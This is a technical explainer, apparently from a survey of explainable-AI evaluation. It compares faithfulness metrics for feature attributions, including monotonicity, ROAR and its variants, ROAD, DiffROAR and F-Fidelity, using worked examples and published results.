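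Liu and colleagues recommend monotonicity for studying the cumulative effect of adding features, and consider it better suited to correlated features than faithfulness correlation. Under monotonicity, two copies of a redundant feature don't both appear useless, because the first copy added gets credit for its effect. But the metric then favours explainers that give all the credit to one copy. B treats $x_2$ and $x_3$ alike and loses points because $x_3$ adds nothing after $x_2$, and the lower-ranked $x_4$ then adds 1. C avoids this by putting $x_3$ last, even though $f$ uses both features in the same way.

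### The rank correlation

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, start from a different idea of importance. They hold that a feature's importance should be proportional to how imprecise the prediction would be if we didn't know the feature's value. Their metric keeps all the other features at their actual values, lets feature $i$ vary, and measures the expected loss

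$$e_i = E\big[\ell\big(f(x),\, f(x_1, \dots, X_i, \dots, x_d)\big)\big].$$

Here $\ell$ is a loss such as squared error, and $X_i$ follows either the feature's own distribution or its distribution given the other features. Monotonicity is the Spearman correlation between the absolute attributions $|a_i|$ and the losses $e_i$.

Like faithfulness correlation, this metric removes one feature at a time. But a feature can have a large expected loss even if replacing it with a baseline doesn't change the prediction. Suppose a model predicts the price of a house from its size, and the house is exactly average in size. Setting its size to the mean leaves the prediction unchanged, so faithfulness correlation with that baseline gives size no importance. If we didn't know the size, however, the price could be far higher or lower, so the expected loss is large. The metric needs no baseline, although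 the user must still choose a distribution and a loss. It also works for any numerical prediction, while AIX360's version relies on class probabilities.

For $f$, with squared error and each feature set by an independent fair coin flip, the expected losses are 4.5, 0, 0 and 0.5. A ranks the features in this order and scores 1.00. C scores 0.11 because it ranks $x_2$ first, even though not knowing $x_2$ adds no loss when $x_3$ is 1. Faithfulness correlation has the same weakness with redundant features.

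Even large errors in the size of attributions don't affect the score if they leave the ranks unchanged, but a small error that changes the ranks can noticeably affect it. For example, changing A's value for $x_2$ from 0 to 0.01 breaks the tie with $x_3$ and lowers the score from 1.00 to 0.95.

### A function with a known formula

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tested the metric on a function whose formula is known,

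$$h(z) = \tfrac{2}{3}e^{z_1 + z_2} - z_4\sin(z_3) + z_3,$$

at the point $(0.24, 0.48, 0.56, 0.99, 0.68, 0.86)$. The last two variables, $z_5$ and $z_6$, have no effect on the output. They compared the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients and random attributions.

With squared error, each variable spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a zero baseline for integrated gradients, we can calculate the values behind the comparison. The table gives absolute attributions, and the last row gives the published monotonicity scores, which these values reproduce:

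| Variable | Expected loss | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 0.51 | 1.37 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| $z_2$ | 0.18 | 1.37 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| $z_3$ | 0.002 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| $z_4$ | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| $z_5$, $z_6$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Monotonicity** | | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.59 |

Random attributions scored 0.12. The gradient scored below 1 only because it gives $z_1$ and $z_2$ equal values. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez argue that integrated gradients is unfaithful here because it ranks $z_1$ below $z_3$ and $z_4$, although not knowing $z_1$ would make the prediction much less certain.

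This conclusion depends on the definition of importance. Integrated gradients divides the difference between the output at this point and the output at zero among the variables, and gives $z_3$ and $z_4$ values of 0.30 and −0.27, which nearly cancel. Raising $z_3$ from 0 to 0.56 adds 0.56 to the output if $z_4$ is 0, but only 0.03 if $z_4$ is 0.99. The expected loss reflects only the case where $z_4$ is 0.99. Exact Shapley values with a zero baseline rank the variables in the same order as integrated gradients, so they would also score 0.59.

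The formula does show that $z_5$ and $z_6$ are irrelevant, although it alone doesn't show how to rank the variables that matter. A test of whether explainers identify the irrelevant variables is therefore more conclusive. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez count the features that an explainer wrongly marks as relevant or irrelevant, a metric they call non-sensitivity. The count was two for random attributions and zero for each of the three real explainers.

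### Groups of words and different regions

The gradient scored nearly perfectly in the first test but 0.00 in a second, in which Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez explained how a neural network assigned a topic to a news excerpt. Integrated gradients scored 0.20 and gradient times input 0.35. The second test used only one excerpt, so the ranking may not hold for others. It also shows what a metric based on individual features can miss.

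They measured how many of the top-ranked words had to stay fixed to keep the expected loss below a chosen tolerance. Integrated gradients needed 6 of the 25 words, compared with 13 for gradient times input and 17 for the gradient. When they replaced all the other words with random ones, the network kept its original prediction about three-quarters of the time for each explainer. So integrated gradients found a much smaller group of words that preserved the prediction about as well, even though it ranked the individual words poorly by their expected losses.

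In *GLEAMS*, Visani, Stanzione and Garreau (2024) later used the rank correlation to test an explainer that divides the input space into boxes and fits a linear model in each. They compared it with LIME, SHAP and partial dependence, which tracks the average output as one feature varies. Partial dependence generally had the highest monotonicity, as we might expect, since it is designed to measure the effect of individual features. It did much worse at identifying which features were relevant when models were trained on only some of them. On the wine data it recovered half of the six relevant features, about as many as expected by chance, while SHAP recovered all six for one type of model and 87% for the other.

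The scores also depended on how far each feature was allowed to vary. Visani and colleagues calculated the expected loss both within the box around each input and over the whole input space. For a tree-based model of house prices, SHAP scored 0.52 and GLEAMS 0.37 within the box, but SHAP scored 0.37 and GLEAMS 0.47 over the whole space. The wider range tests how the model behaves far from the input, which may include off-distribution inputs.

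## ROAR: removing features and retraining the model

Most of the metrics so far involve running the original model on inputs with features removed. An image classifier may fail on a photograph with most of its pixels greyed out because its training data contained nothing similar. A fall in accuracy could therefore come from lost information or from unfamiliar input. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the second effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet image with a constant value, the accuracy of a trained ResNet50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet50 trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still in the images, but the original network couldn't use it.

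Their metric, remove and retrain (ROAR), does the same with the pixels that an explainer ranks highest. A better explainer should make the new network's accuracy fall further. The German research centre DFKI, in its online catalogue of explanation metrics, treats ROAR as the best-known metric that uses retraining. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) calls it widely used but warns against using it indiscriminately.

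### Why off-distribution inputs are a problem

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think that the case for retraining needs a stronger argument. They point out that if a single trained model's confidence falls when someone replaces features, the replacement clearly caused the fall. Asking what the model would have done if such inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model with different training data.

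Their own objection is that a model's response to unfamiliar inputs depends largely on the random seed, the training settings and the assumptions built into the model's design, because the training data don't determine it. Suppose we train the language model BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, and explain a prediction by replacing the word with a placeholder symbol. The placeholder never appeared in the sentiment data, so the model couldn't learn a sensible output for it, yet every explanation compares the model's output for the word with its output for the placeholder. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but this one partly reflects the seed, settings and design. The same is true of a metric that uses unfamiliar inputs.

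In the four-feature example, the models $f$ and $g$ fit the data equally well, so training with different seeds could produce either one. The seed could therefore change the faithfulness correlation of attribution C from 0.26 on $f$ to 1.00 on $g$. An engineer who worries that the sensor for $x_2$ might fail would still need to know which model is running.

Hase and colleagues propose making the altered inputs familiar to the model during training. For each text in a training batch, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets and made the models much more robust to missing words. Unlike ROAR, which scores an explainer over a whole dataset, the method can test a single explanation of one model's prediction. But the model has to be trained this way, so the method can't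 test explanations of a model already in use without replacing that model.

### The procedure

ROAR starts with a trained network and an explainer. Hooker and colleagues carry it out as follows:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training set and the test set, and rank the pixels within each image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with the mean of each colour channel. Each percentage gives a new training set and a new test set.
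3. Train a network with the same architecture on each new training set, starting from random weights, and measure its accuracy on the matching test set.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the accuracies, because separate training runs give slightly different networks.
5. Do the same with two control rankings that don't depend on the network. One is random. The other comes from a Sobel filter, a fixed formula that highlights edges.

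If an explainer's ranking reflects anything about the network, accuracy should fall further with that ranking than with either control.

ROAR measures the accuracy of retrained networks, although the attributions describe the original one. Hooker and colleagues argue that the test is still meaningful, because if accuracy falls, the removed pixels very likely informed the original network. This inference is reasonable, since a network that does much better with the pixels than any retrained network does without them is presumably using something in them. However, it applies to the removed pixels as a group, and some of them may be irrelevant. If accuracy does not fall, the result is harder to interpret, because the original network may have ignored the removed pixels or the remaining pixels may carry the same information.

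### A test with sixteen features

To check that retraining helps, Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, of which only four were informative:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10}, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } z > 0 \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}.$$

The signal $z$ determines the label and reaches only the first four features, because $a$ is zero for the other twelve. The disturbance $\eta$ shifts all the features at once, by amounts given in $d$, and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise. Both $a$ and $d$ stay fixed across the dataset.

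They fitted a linear model by least squares and removed features in the correct order, in random order, and in the worst order, with the twelve uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even with the worst order, which made a completely wrong ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy with the worst order stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

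The early fall without retraining was more than an artefact, though. With plenty of data, the least-squares weight on feature $i$ is proportional to

$$a_i - d_i\,\frac{a \cdot d}{d \cdot d + 0.01}.$$

For the twelve uninformative features, $a_i$ is zero but the weight generally isn't. The model uses these features to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the informative ones. If we delete them without retraining, the disturbance returns and accuracy falls. A retrained model can cancel most of the disturbance by comparing the four informative features with each other, so it hardly needs the other twelve. The original model depended on them, and an attribution that gave them credit would be faithful to it. ROAR counts that attribution as wrong because ROAR measures how much information about the label the features carry.

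### Results on images

The main experiments used ResNet50 networks and the image datasets ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds). Hooker and colleagues tested 18 rankings, most of them built on three basic explainers: the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that blocks negative signals as they pass back through the network. SmoothGrad, which can be applied to any of the three, averaged the attributions for 15 noisy copies of each image. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the attributions before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

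The table gives the test accuracy (%) of networks retrained with 90% of the pixels removed. Lower accuracy indicates a better explainer. The last two rows show methods applied to the gradient.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
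| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

With retraining, the three basic explainers did worse than both controls on every dataset, although all three had seemed to work without it. Ordinary SmoothGrad made the gradient explainer even worse. On Birdsnap, a network retrained without the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest reached 65.02% accuracy, almost the same as on intact images. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than all the other methods.

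Those two methods are nearly the same. Variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so the methods agree when the mean is close to zero, as it seemed to be for many images. Both tended to remove whole objects, whereas the other explainers removed pixels scattered across the image. Hooker and colleagues left open why this happens and why it helps. A later explanation is that ROAR generally favours blurry attributions.

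Squaring alone explains a small part of the gain. It moved all three basic explainers from worse than random to slightly better than random. Squaring ranks pixels by the size of their attributions, regardless of sign. Without it, pixels with large negative attributions rank last and stay in the image, even though they may strongly affect the output.

### Keeping the important pixels

Hooker and colleagues also tried the reverse test, keep and retrain (KAR), which keeps the highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest, so a good explainer should preserve accuracy. They found that KAR distinguished poorly between explainers and concluded that it is easier to find pixels worth keeping than pixels whose removal lowers accuracy the most.

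On ImageNet, a network retrained on a random tenth of the pixels reaches 63.60% accuracy, so an explainer can improve on this by at most 13 points. Accuracy ranges from about 53% to 71% when the explainer selects the tenth to keep, and from about 10% to 70% when it selects the nine-tenths to remove.

KAR is more informative on Birdsnap, where keeping a random tenth of the pixels gives only 37.24% accuracy. Keeping the tenth that integrated gradients ranks highest gives 62.64%, so by this test the method is much better than chance. Keeping its lowest-ranked tenth, which is what ROAR leaves after removing 90% of the pixels, gives 60.30%, also far above the random result. This may be partly because the lowest-ranked pixels have the most negative attributions and may also lie on the bird. The pattern of removed pixels can also give the retrained network information about the object. In either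 case, the poor ROAR score doesn't mean that integrated gradients chose its pixels no better than at random.

### The cost of retraining

The study needed 540 modified datasets to cover 18 rankings, five percentages, both tests and three datasets. Training five networks on each comes to 2,700 runs, 900 of them on ImageNet. The attributions also take a lot of computation, because ROAR needs one for every training image. SmoothGrad-Squared applied to integrated gradients uses 15 noisy copies of each image and 25 gradient evaluations per copy, or about 500 million evaluations for the 1.33 million images in ImageNet's training and test sets.

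Few groups have enough computing power for this. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) compared eight explainers at five percentages with three training runs each, or 120 runs per dataset. They used Birdsnap and CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny images, and left out ImageNet because it would have taken too much computation. The gradient and integrated gradients again did badly, so a different group has now confirmed that result. GradCAM, which builds a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer and enlarges it to the size of the image, did well. Only one version of their proposed explainer beat it, and that version also enlarges a coarse map. They suggest that smooth maps cover a feature completely, while grainy ones leave fragments that the new network can use.

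ROAR takes much less computation on small tabular datasets. For $d$ features, Liu and colleagues need $d + 1$ versions of the dataset for each explainer, and their synthetic training sets contain only 1,000 rows.

### ROAR scores for the three attributions

In the four-feature example the output is a number, so we can replace accuracy with the share of the output's variance that a retrained model can still explain. The variance of $f$ across the data is 6.5, of which $x_1$ accounts for 2.25, $x_4$ for 0.25, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ together for 4. A retrained model can explain all 4 units of variance from either $x_2$ or $x_3$ alone, because they are always equal.

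For the table, we assume that retraining finds the best possible model. We also use each attribution's feature order for every row, whereas ROAR normally computes a new attribution for each row.

| Attribution | Order of removal | After one | After two | After three | Mean (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x_1, x_4, x_2$ | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| B | $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
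| C | $x_2, x_1, x_4$ | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

B has the lowest possible mean. The average over all 24 orders is 0.67, so A is only slightly better than random and C is worse.

These scores would be the same for $g$, for which C is exactly right, so a correct attribution can do worse than the random control. Hooker and colleagues warn that ROAR can mislead when a model ignores some of its inputs, and they recommend masking those inputs before any retraining. If we mask $x_3$ from the start, C's mean falls to 0.14, the lowest possible, while B gets 0.24 and A gets 0.42. But we have to know in advance that $g$ ignores $x_3$, which is the kind of thing we use an explainer to find out. Hooker and colleagues consider the correction unnecessary for deep networks, where all the inputs can contribute to a prediction.

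### Turning the curve into one number

Hooker and colleagues compared whole curves of accuracy against the percentage removed. Later researchers reduced each curve to the area under it, which is roughly what the means in the last table measure. As with deletion curves, an average can hide a change of order. A, for example, is slightly ahead of B after two removals but far behind after three. The order also changes in the image results, where guided backpropagation was slightly better than random on all three datasets with 10% of the pixels removed (by 1.6 points on Birdsnap) but much worse with 90% removed. The start of the curve is more relevant for someone who only wants to find the few most important pixels.

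XAI-Bench defines its ROAR score in two incompatible ways. In the main text, it is the area under the curve. In the appendix, it is the fraction of correctly ordered steps, as in XAI-Bench's monotonicity, but with retrained models. With enough data, a model retrained on a set of features $S$ to minimise squared error outputs the conditional expectation $E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$, which monotonicity also uses. Under ideal retraining, the second definition would therefore give the same scores as monotonicity: 2/3 for A, 1/3 for B and 1 for C. These scores rank C first and B last, the reverse of the ranking by area.

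The formula in the appendix has two problems. It rewards growing effects, as the printed monotonicity formula does. It also requires each new model to be trained on data without the top-ranked features and then tested on inputs that contain only those features, which would bring back the off-distribution inputs that retraining was meant to avoid. The published tables mark higher ROAR scores as better, whereas a smaller area under an accuracy curve is better, so it is unclear from the tables which quantity the benchmark reports.

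Another difference is that XAI-Bench replaces a removed feature with its expected value given the remaining features, whereas Hooker and colleagues use a fixed mean. In the four-feature data, if $x_2$ were removed while $x_3$ remained, the replacement values would equal the originals, so the training set would not change.

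## What ROAR misses, and the variants built to repair it

Because ROAR trains new models, a ranking's score depends only on the data and on what a new model can learn from it. Attribution C therefore comes last of the three even when we are explaining $g$, for which it is exactly right. Removing $x_2$ deprives $g$ of its most important input, but a retrained model can get the same values from $x_3$.

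Hooker and colleagues defend ROAR by arguing that a fall in accuracy points to features the original model used. The model $g$ also shows that this applies only to the removed features as a group. In B's order, removing $x_2$ leaves the share of variance explained at 0.65, and then removing $x_3$, which $g$ ignores, causes the largest fall, to 0.04.

ROAR is easier to defend as a test of how an explainer performs on a type of model. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, accept that retraining evaluates a model architecture and not a particular trained model. Suppose we fit a linear model to the four-feature data by gradient descent, starting with all weights at zero. Nothing in the data favours $x_2$ over $x_3$, so we get

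$$3x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4,$$

which matches $f$ and $g$ on every row. B is exactly right for this model, so ROAR's preference for B is correct for linear models trained in this way. But a bank that has to explain a refusal needs to know about the model it actually used, which might be $g$.

### Redundant features and Recursive ROAR

Accuracy under ROAR may not fall until every copy of a piece of information is gone. Hooker and colleagues remove features at several levels partly for this reason, expecting a sharp drop when the last copy disappears. This can reveal redundancy in the data, but it doesn't help an explainer that correctly identifies the one copy the model uses. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a film review, "The movie is great. I really liked it." If an explainer picks out "great" and we mask it, a retrained model can still infer the sentiment from "liked".

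Recursive ROAR addresses this by recomputing the attributions after each round of masking. It masks the highest-ranked 10% of the words, retrains the model, and runs the explainer on the retrained model to choose the next 10%. Words that are already masked stay masked. Once "great" is masked, the retrained model has to rely on "liked", so a faithful explainer should now rank "liked" highly.

On $g$, an explainer that is exact for additive models first returns C, so we remove $x_2$. The retrained model is $3x_1 + 4x_3 + x_4$, and the explainer now ranks $x_3$ first. We remove $x_3$ next, and then $x_1$. The explained shares after the three removals are 1.00, 0.38 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.47. The explainer's score has gone from worse than random to nearly as good as that of B's order, but the improvement comes from explaining a new model that does use $x_3$. Recursive ROAR scores an explainer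 on a series of models, so it is even further than ROAR from testing a single attribution.

Madsen and colleagues first tested Recursive ROAR on the 16-feature data from the original ROAR study, using the weights of a linear model as the attribution. It gave the same curve as removing the four informative features first, while ordinary ROAR gave a worse one. This shows that recursion handles the redundancy in those data.

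They then tested four explainers on eight text datasets, with a recurrent network (an LSTM) and with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. To reduce each curve to one number, they compared it with the curve for random masking. If $b(r)$ and $p(r)$ are the performance after masking a share $r$ of the words at random and by attribution, the score is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - p(r)\big)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - b(1)\big)\,dr}.$$

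The score is 0 for an explainer no better than random, and would be 100% if performance immediately fell to its level with everything masked. The table gives some of the scores (%), averaged over five training runs. Attention is the weight the LSTM places on each word, and RoBERTa has no single equivalent.

| Dataset | LSTM: attention | LSTM: gradient | LSTM: integrated gradients | RoBERTa: gradient | RoBERTa: integrated gradients |
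|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| bAbI-3 (artificial questions) | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

No explainer was best throughout. Integrated gradients did worse than random on SNLI with the LSTM but was the best explainer with RoBERTa. Some estimates are imprecise. Integrated gradients scored −27.9 on bAbI-3, with a 95% confidence interval from about −77 to −10. Still, the differences are large enough to conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so a ranking of explainers from one benchmark may not apply elsewhere.

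Recursion made the most difference on the Diabetes data, where the records average over 2,000 words and repeat a lot of information. Ordinary ROAR could not show that the gradient was better than random for either model, but Recursive ROAR clearly did. The repair is only partial, because the tenth of the words masked at each step can include several copies of one clue and miss other clues. For RoBERTa on these records, masking about 51 words at once by integrated gradients left performance at 65%, while masking ten words one at a time, with retraining after each, lowered it to 55%.

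### Class information in the mask

Retraining also lets the new model learn from the pattern of removal. Madsen and colleagues illustrate this with the word "and" in film reviews. Suppose "and" is slightly more common in positive reviews, and an explainer, asked to explain the correct label, ranks it highly only in those. Masking then removes "and" only from the positive reviews. Any remaining "and" now perfectly predicts a negative review, so accuracy can rise as words are masked. The researchers saw small rises of this kind, mostly on the artificial bAbI tasks. Recursive ROAR can reduce the problem by masking the remaining "and"s at a later step, but it doesn't always.

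The shape of the mask can reveal the class in images too. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a task where the class is the side of the image an object is on, left or right. A good explainer marks the object, and ROAR greys it out. The retrained network can still predict the class from which side is grey, so accuracy stays high and the explainer gets a poor score.

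They separate this effect from the information in the remaining pixels using mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If $Y$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $X'$ the altered image, then

$$I(X'; Y) = I(Y; X' \mid M) + I(Y; M) - I(Y; M \mid X').$$

The left-hand side largely determines the accuracy a retrained network can reach. On the right, $I(Y; X' \mid M)$ is the class information the altered image adds to the mask, which is what ROAR should measure. $I(Y; M)$ is the class information in the mask alone, and the subtracted term is the class information the mask would add to the altered image. If every removed pixel has the same recognisable colour, the mask is visible in the image, so the subtracted term is zero and the left-hand side includes all the class information in the mask.

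This effect can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, without pixel values. With masks from integrated gradients smoothed by SmoothGrad, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. Such leakage may also explain why, in the original ROAR study, removing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest hardly affected accuracy on Birdsnap.

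The remedy, noisy linear imputation, fills the gaps less conspicuously. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbours are missing too, the averages form a system of linear equations that a computer can solve quickly. Adding a little random noise then hides the exact linear relationship. A small network trained to spot the replaced pixels was almost never wrong when they all had one colour, but was much less accurate when they were filled in this way.

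To test it, Rong and colleagues ranked eight explainers on CIFAR-10, removing either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked pixels first. The table gives the Spearman correlations between the resulting explainer rankings.

| Rankings compared | Single colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Highest first and lowest first, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest first and lowest first, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
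| With and without retraining, highest first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, lowest first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining hardly changed the rankings under the new method, so remove and debias (ROAD) skips retraining and runs the original model on the filled-in images. Scoring integrated gradients took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR on the same hardware.

Greater consistency doesn't prove that the rankings are right, since two tests can share an error. We also shouldn't expect perfect agreement between the two orders of removal, because the best deletion order for $f$ differs from the best insertion order, and Rong and colleagues suggest that an explainer might be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

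ROAD appears to answer the main objection to ROAR because it scores the model that the explainer explained, but it could make the same mistake as ROAR on $g$. Suppose we apply the idea behind ROAD to the four-feature data and replace each removed feature with its expected value given the features that remain. If we remove $x_2$, the replacement is a copy of $x_3$, so the output of $g$ doesn't change. Good imputation keeps inputs realistic by restoring information, including information that the attribution was right to remove. Because $g$ is linear, its output on the filled-in data equals the prediction of an ideal retrained model, so the three attributions get the same scores as with ROAR and C is still last. Image classifiers are not linear and the imputation is only approximate, but a similar effect may partly explain why retraining made so little difference.

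### The bias towards blurry attributions

A network can often recover an isolated missing pixel from those around it, because neighbouring pixels are so similar (Rong and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.89 on CIFAR-10). A missing block is much harder to recover. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, in a version revised for a 2026 workshop, demonstrates this on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, using random masks that depend on neither the model nor the content of the image. After removing half of the pixels, retrained accuracy was 71.0% when the pixels were scattered and 28.2% when they formed a single rectangle. With 90% removed, the figures were 62.0% and 5.3%. An explainer could therefore improve its ROAR score just by grouping the pixels it ranks highly.

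The paper supports this with an argument from information theory:

1. Let $Z$ stand for the trained model and the explainer, and $A$ for the attribution they produce for an image $X$. The quantity $I(Z; A \mid X)$ measures how much the attribution reveals about $Z$ once we know the image.
2. Apply a fixed blurring filter to $A$, giving $\tilde A$. The filter uses nothing but $A$, so $\tilde A$ can depend on $Z$ only through $A$.
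3. By the data processing inequality, which says that processing a signal cannot add information about its source, $I(Z; \tilde A \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X)$.
4. A good ROAR score requires something different, namely that the altered image contains little information about the label. The inequality doesn't prevent blurring from reducing that information.
5. A better ROAR score is therefore not, by itself, evidence that an attribution contains more information about the model.

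A two-pixel example in the paper proves that an attribution can contain less information about $Z$ and still get a better ROAR score. Each pixel is an independent fair coin flip, and the label equals the first pixel. The attribution is $(2, 1)$ or $(1, 2)$ with equal probability, depending on $Z$, and ROAR sets the higher-ranked pixel to zero. The best retrained classifier is then right 75% of the time. Suppose the attribution is replaced with its sum, 3, for the first pixel and slightly less than 3 for the second. This new attribution is always the same, so it contains no information about $Z$. But ROAR now always removes the first pixel, which lowers accuracy to 50% and so gives a better score.

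The processing in this example happens to favour the pixel that determines the label, so the proof shows what can happen but not how often. Information about the model is also different from faithfulness. Reversing the sign of every entry in an attribution loses no information, yet it turns the best ranking into the worst. Blurring, conversely, could discard information and still make the ranking more faithful by averaging out noise. The inequality therefore implies that a better score doesn't prove an attribution contains more information, but it can't show that blurring makes an attribution less faithful.

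The effect was common in experiments with two simple filters, a Gaussian blur and one that replaces each value with the largest nearby. Each filter was applied to nine attribution and baseline maps on each of CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), at three levels of removal, giving 81 comparisons per filter. Under ROAR, the Gaussian blur lowered accuracy in 76 comparisons and the other filter in 74. Under ROAD, the figures were 78 and 76. ROAD therefore has the same bias, as expected, because it can fill in an isolated pixel almost perfectly from its neighbours but not the middle of a large block.

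Blurriness also predicted much of the ranking without filtering. For each dataset and level of removal, the paper compared the accuracy for each explainer with the total variation of its masks, a measure of how often neighbouring pixels differ. A linear fit explained 82% to 95% of the variance in accuracy. This is only a correlation across a handful of explainers, and the blurrier ones might also be more faithful. GradCAM was an exception to the filtering results, probably because its maps are already smooth.

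Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) had seen the same thing in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* with their own explainer, InputIBA, which adds noise to the input to find the pixels a network needs for its prediction. In a ROAR test on CIFAR-10, InputIBA came slightly behind GradCAM and another explainer that produces smooth maps. The researchers suspected smoothness was the reason, so they smoothed InputIBA's attributions, and its result became similar to the other two.

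Blurring may explain some of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad in the original ROAR study, but not all of it, because ordinary SmoothGrad averages over the same noisy copies and did badly. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* recommends reporting total variation next to the ROAR score. Smoothing all the attributions to a similar degree before comparing them would be a more direct check.

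### DiffROAR

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tests whether pixels with large gradients matter more than pixels with small ones. ROAR scores don't compare the two groups directly, so the paper introduces DiffROAR. This metric is the accuracy of a model trained on images that keep only the highest-ranked share $k$ of the pixels, minus the accuracy of a model trained on images that keep only the lowest-ranked share $k$. A positive result means the highly ranked pixels are more informative, and a random ranking scores zero on average.

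For the four-feature data we can again use the share of variance that an ideal model explains:

| Attribution | Keep one | Keep two | Keep three | Mean (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.27 | −0.23 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

C now scores better than both random and A. But it scores zero when we keep one feature, because $x_3$, which it ranks last, is as informative about the output as $x_2$, which it ranks first. These scores also depend only on the data, so they are the same for $f$ and $g$.

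Shah and colleagues applied DiffROAR to the size of the gradient on four image datasets, with five runs for each setting. For a standard network with two hidden layers on SVHN, the score was positive at every level below 100%, as it should be. In other settings, standard networks could violate the assumption badly. Networks trained adversarially, on images altered to cause mistakes, satisfied it much more consistently. So the same explainer can be informative for one network and misleading for another with the same architecture.

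Because retraining alone couldn't settle which features a network used, Shah and colleagues also built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the informative region is known. Each image has a handwritten digit in one half and a meaningless pattern in the other, and the digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. The gradients of standard networks highlighted both halves, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. In the standard networks, the gradient for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images, which Shah and colleagues call feature leakage. They proved that this occurs for a very wide network with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the task. This evidence doesn't depend on retraining, so it independently supports the DiffROAR results.

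### Fine-tuning instead of retraining

ROAR trains new models for each explainer, using masks that the explainer chose. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) instead fine-tunes one copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, and uses that copy to score every explainer. The random masks don't depend on the explainer or the class, so the copy can't learn to predict the class from their shape. Fine-tuning once also takes much less computation when there are many explainers to compare.

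The copy only learns to handle a limited amount of missing input. If fine-tuning removed at most a share $\beta$ of the input, F-Fidelity never removes more than that share during scoring. For an image with 1,000 pixels and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 100 pixels. If the explainer marks 400 pixels as important and we plan to remove half of them, F-Fidelity removes a random 100 of the 400 instead of 200 and measures how far accuracy falls. A second score does the same with the pixels that the explainer marks as unimportant, and removing these should hardly change accuracy.

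To test F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues made progressively worse versions of an explainer by adding random noise, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. On images, text and time series, the metric recovered this ranking better than earlier metrics. Removal without fine-tuning sometimes scored random attributions above ones that matched the known answer. The test assumes that the original explainer was good, since adding noise to one that was worse than random would improve it. It also shows only that F-Fidelity can detect added noise, which is easier than ranking two explainers that work in different ways.

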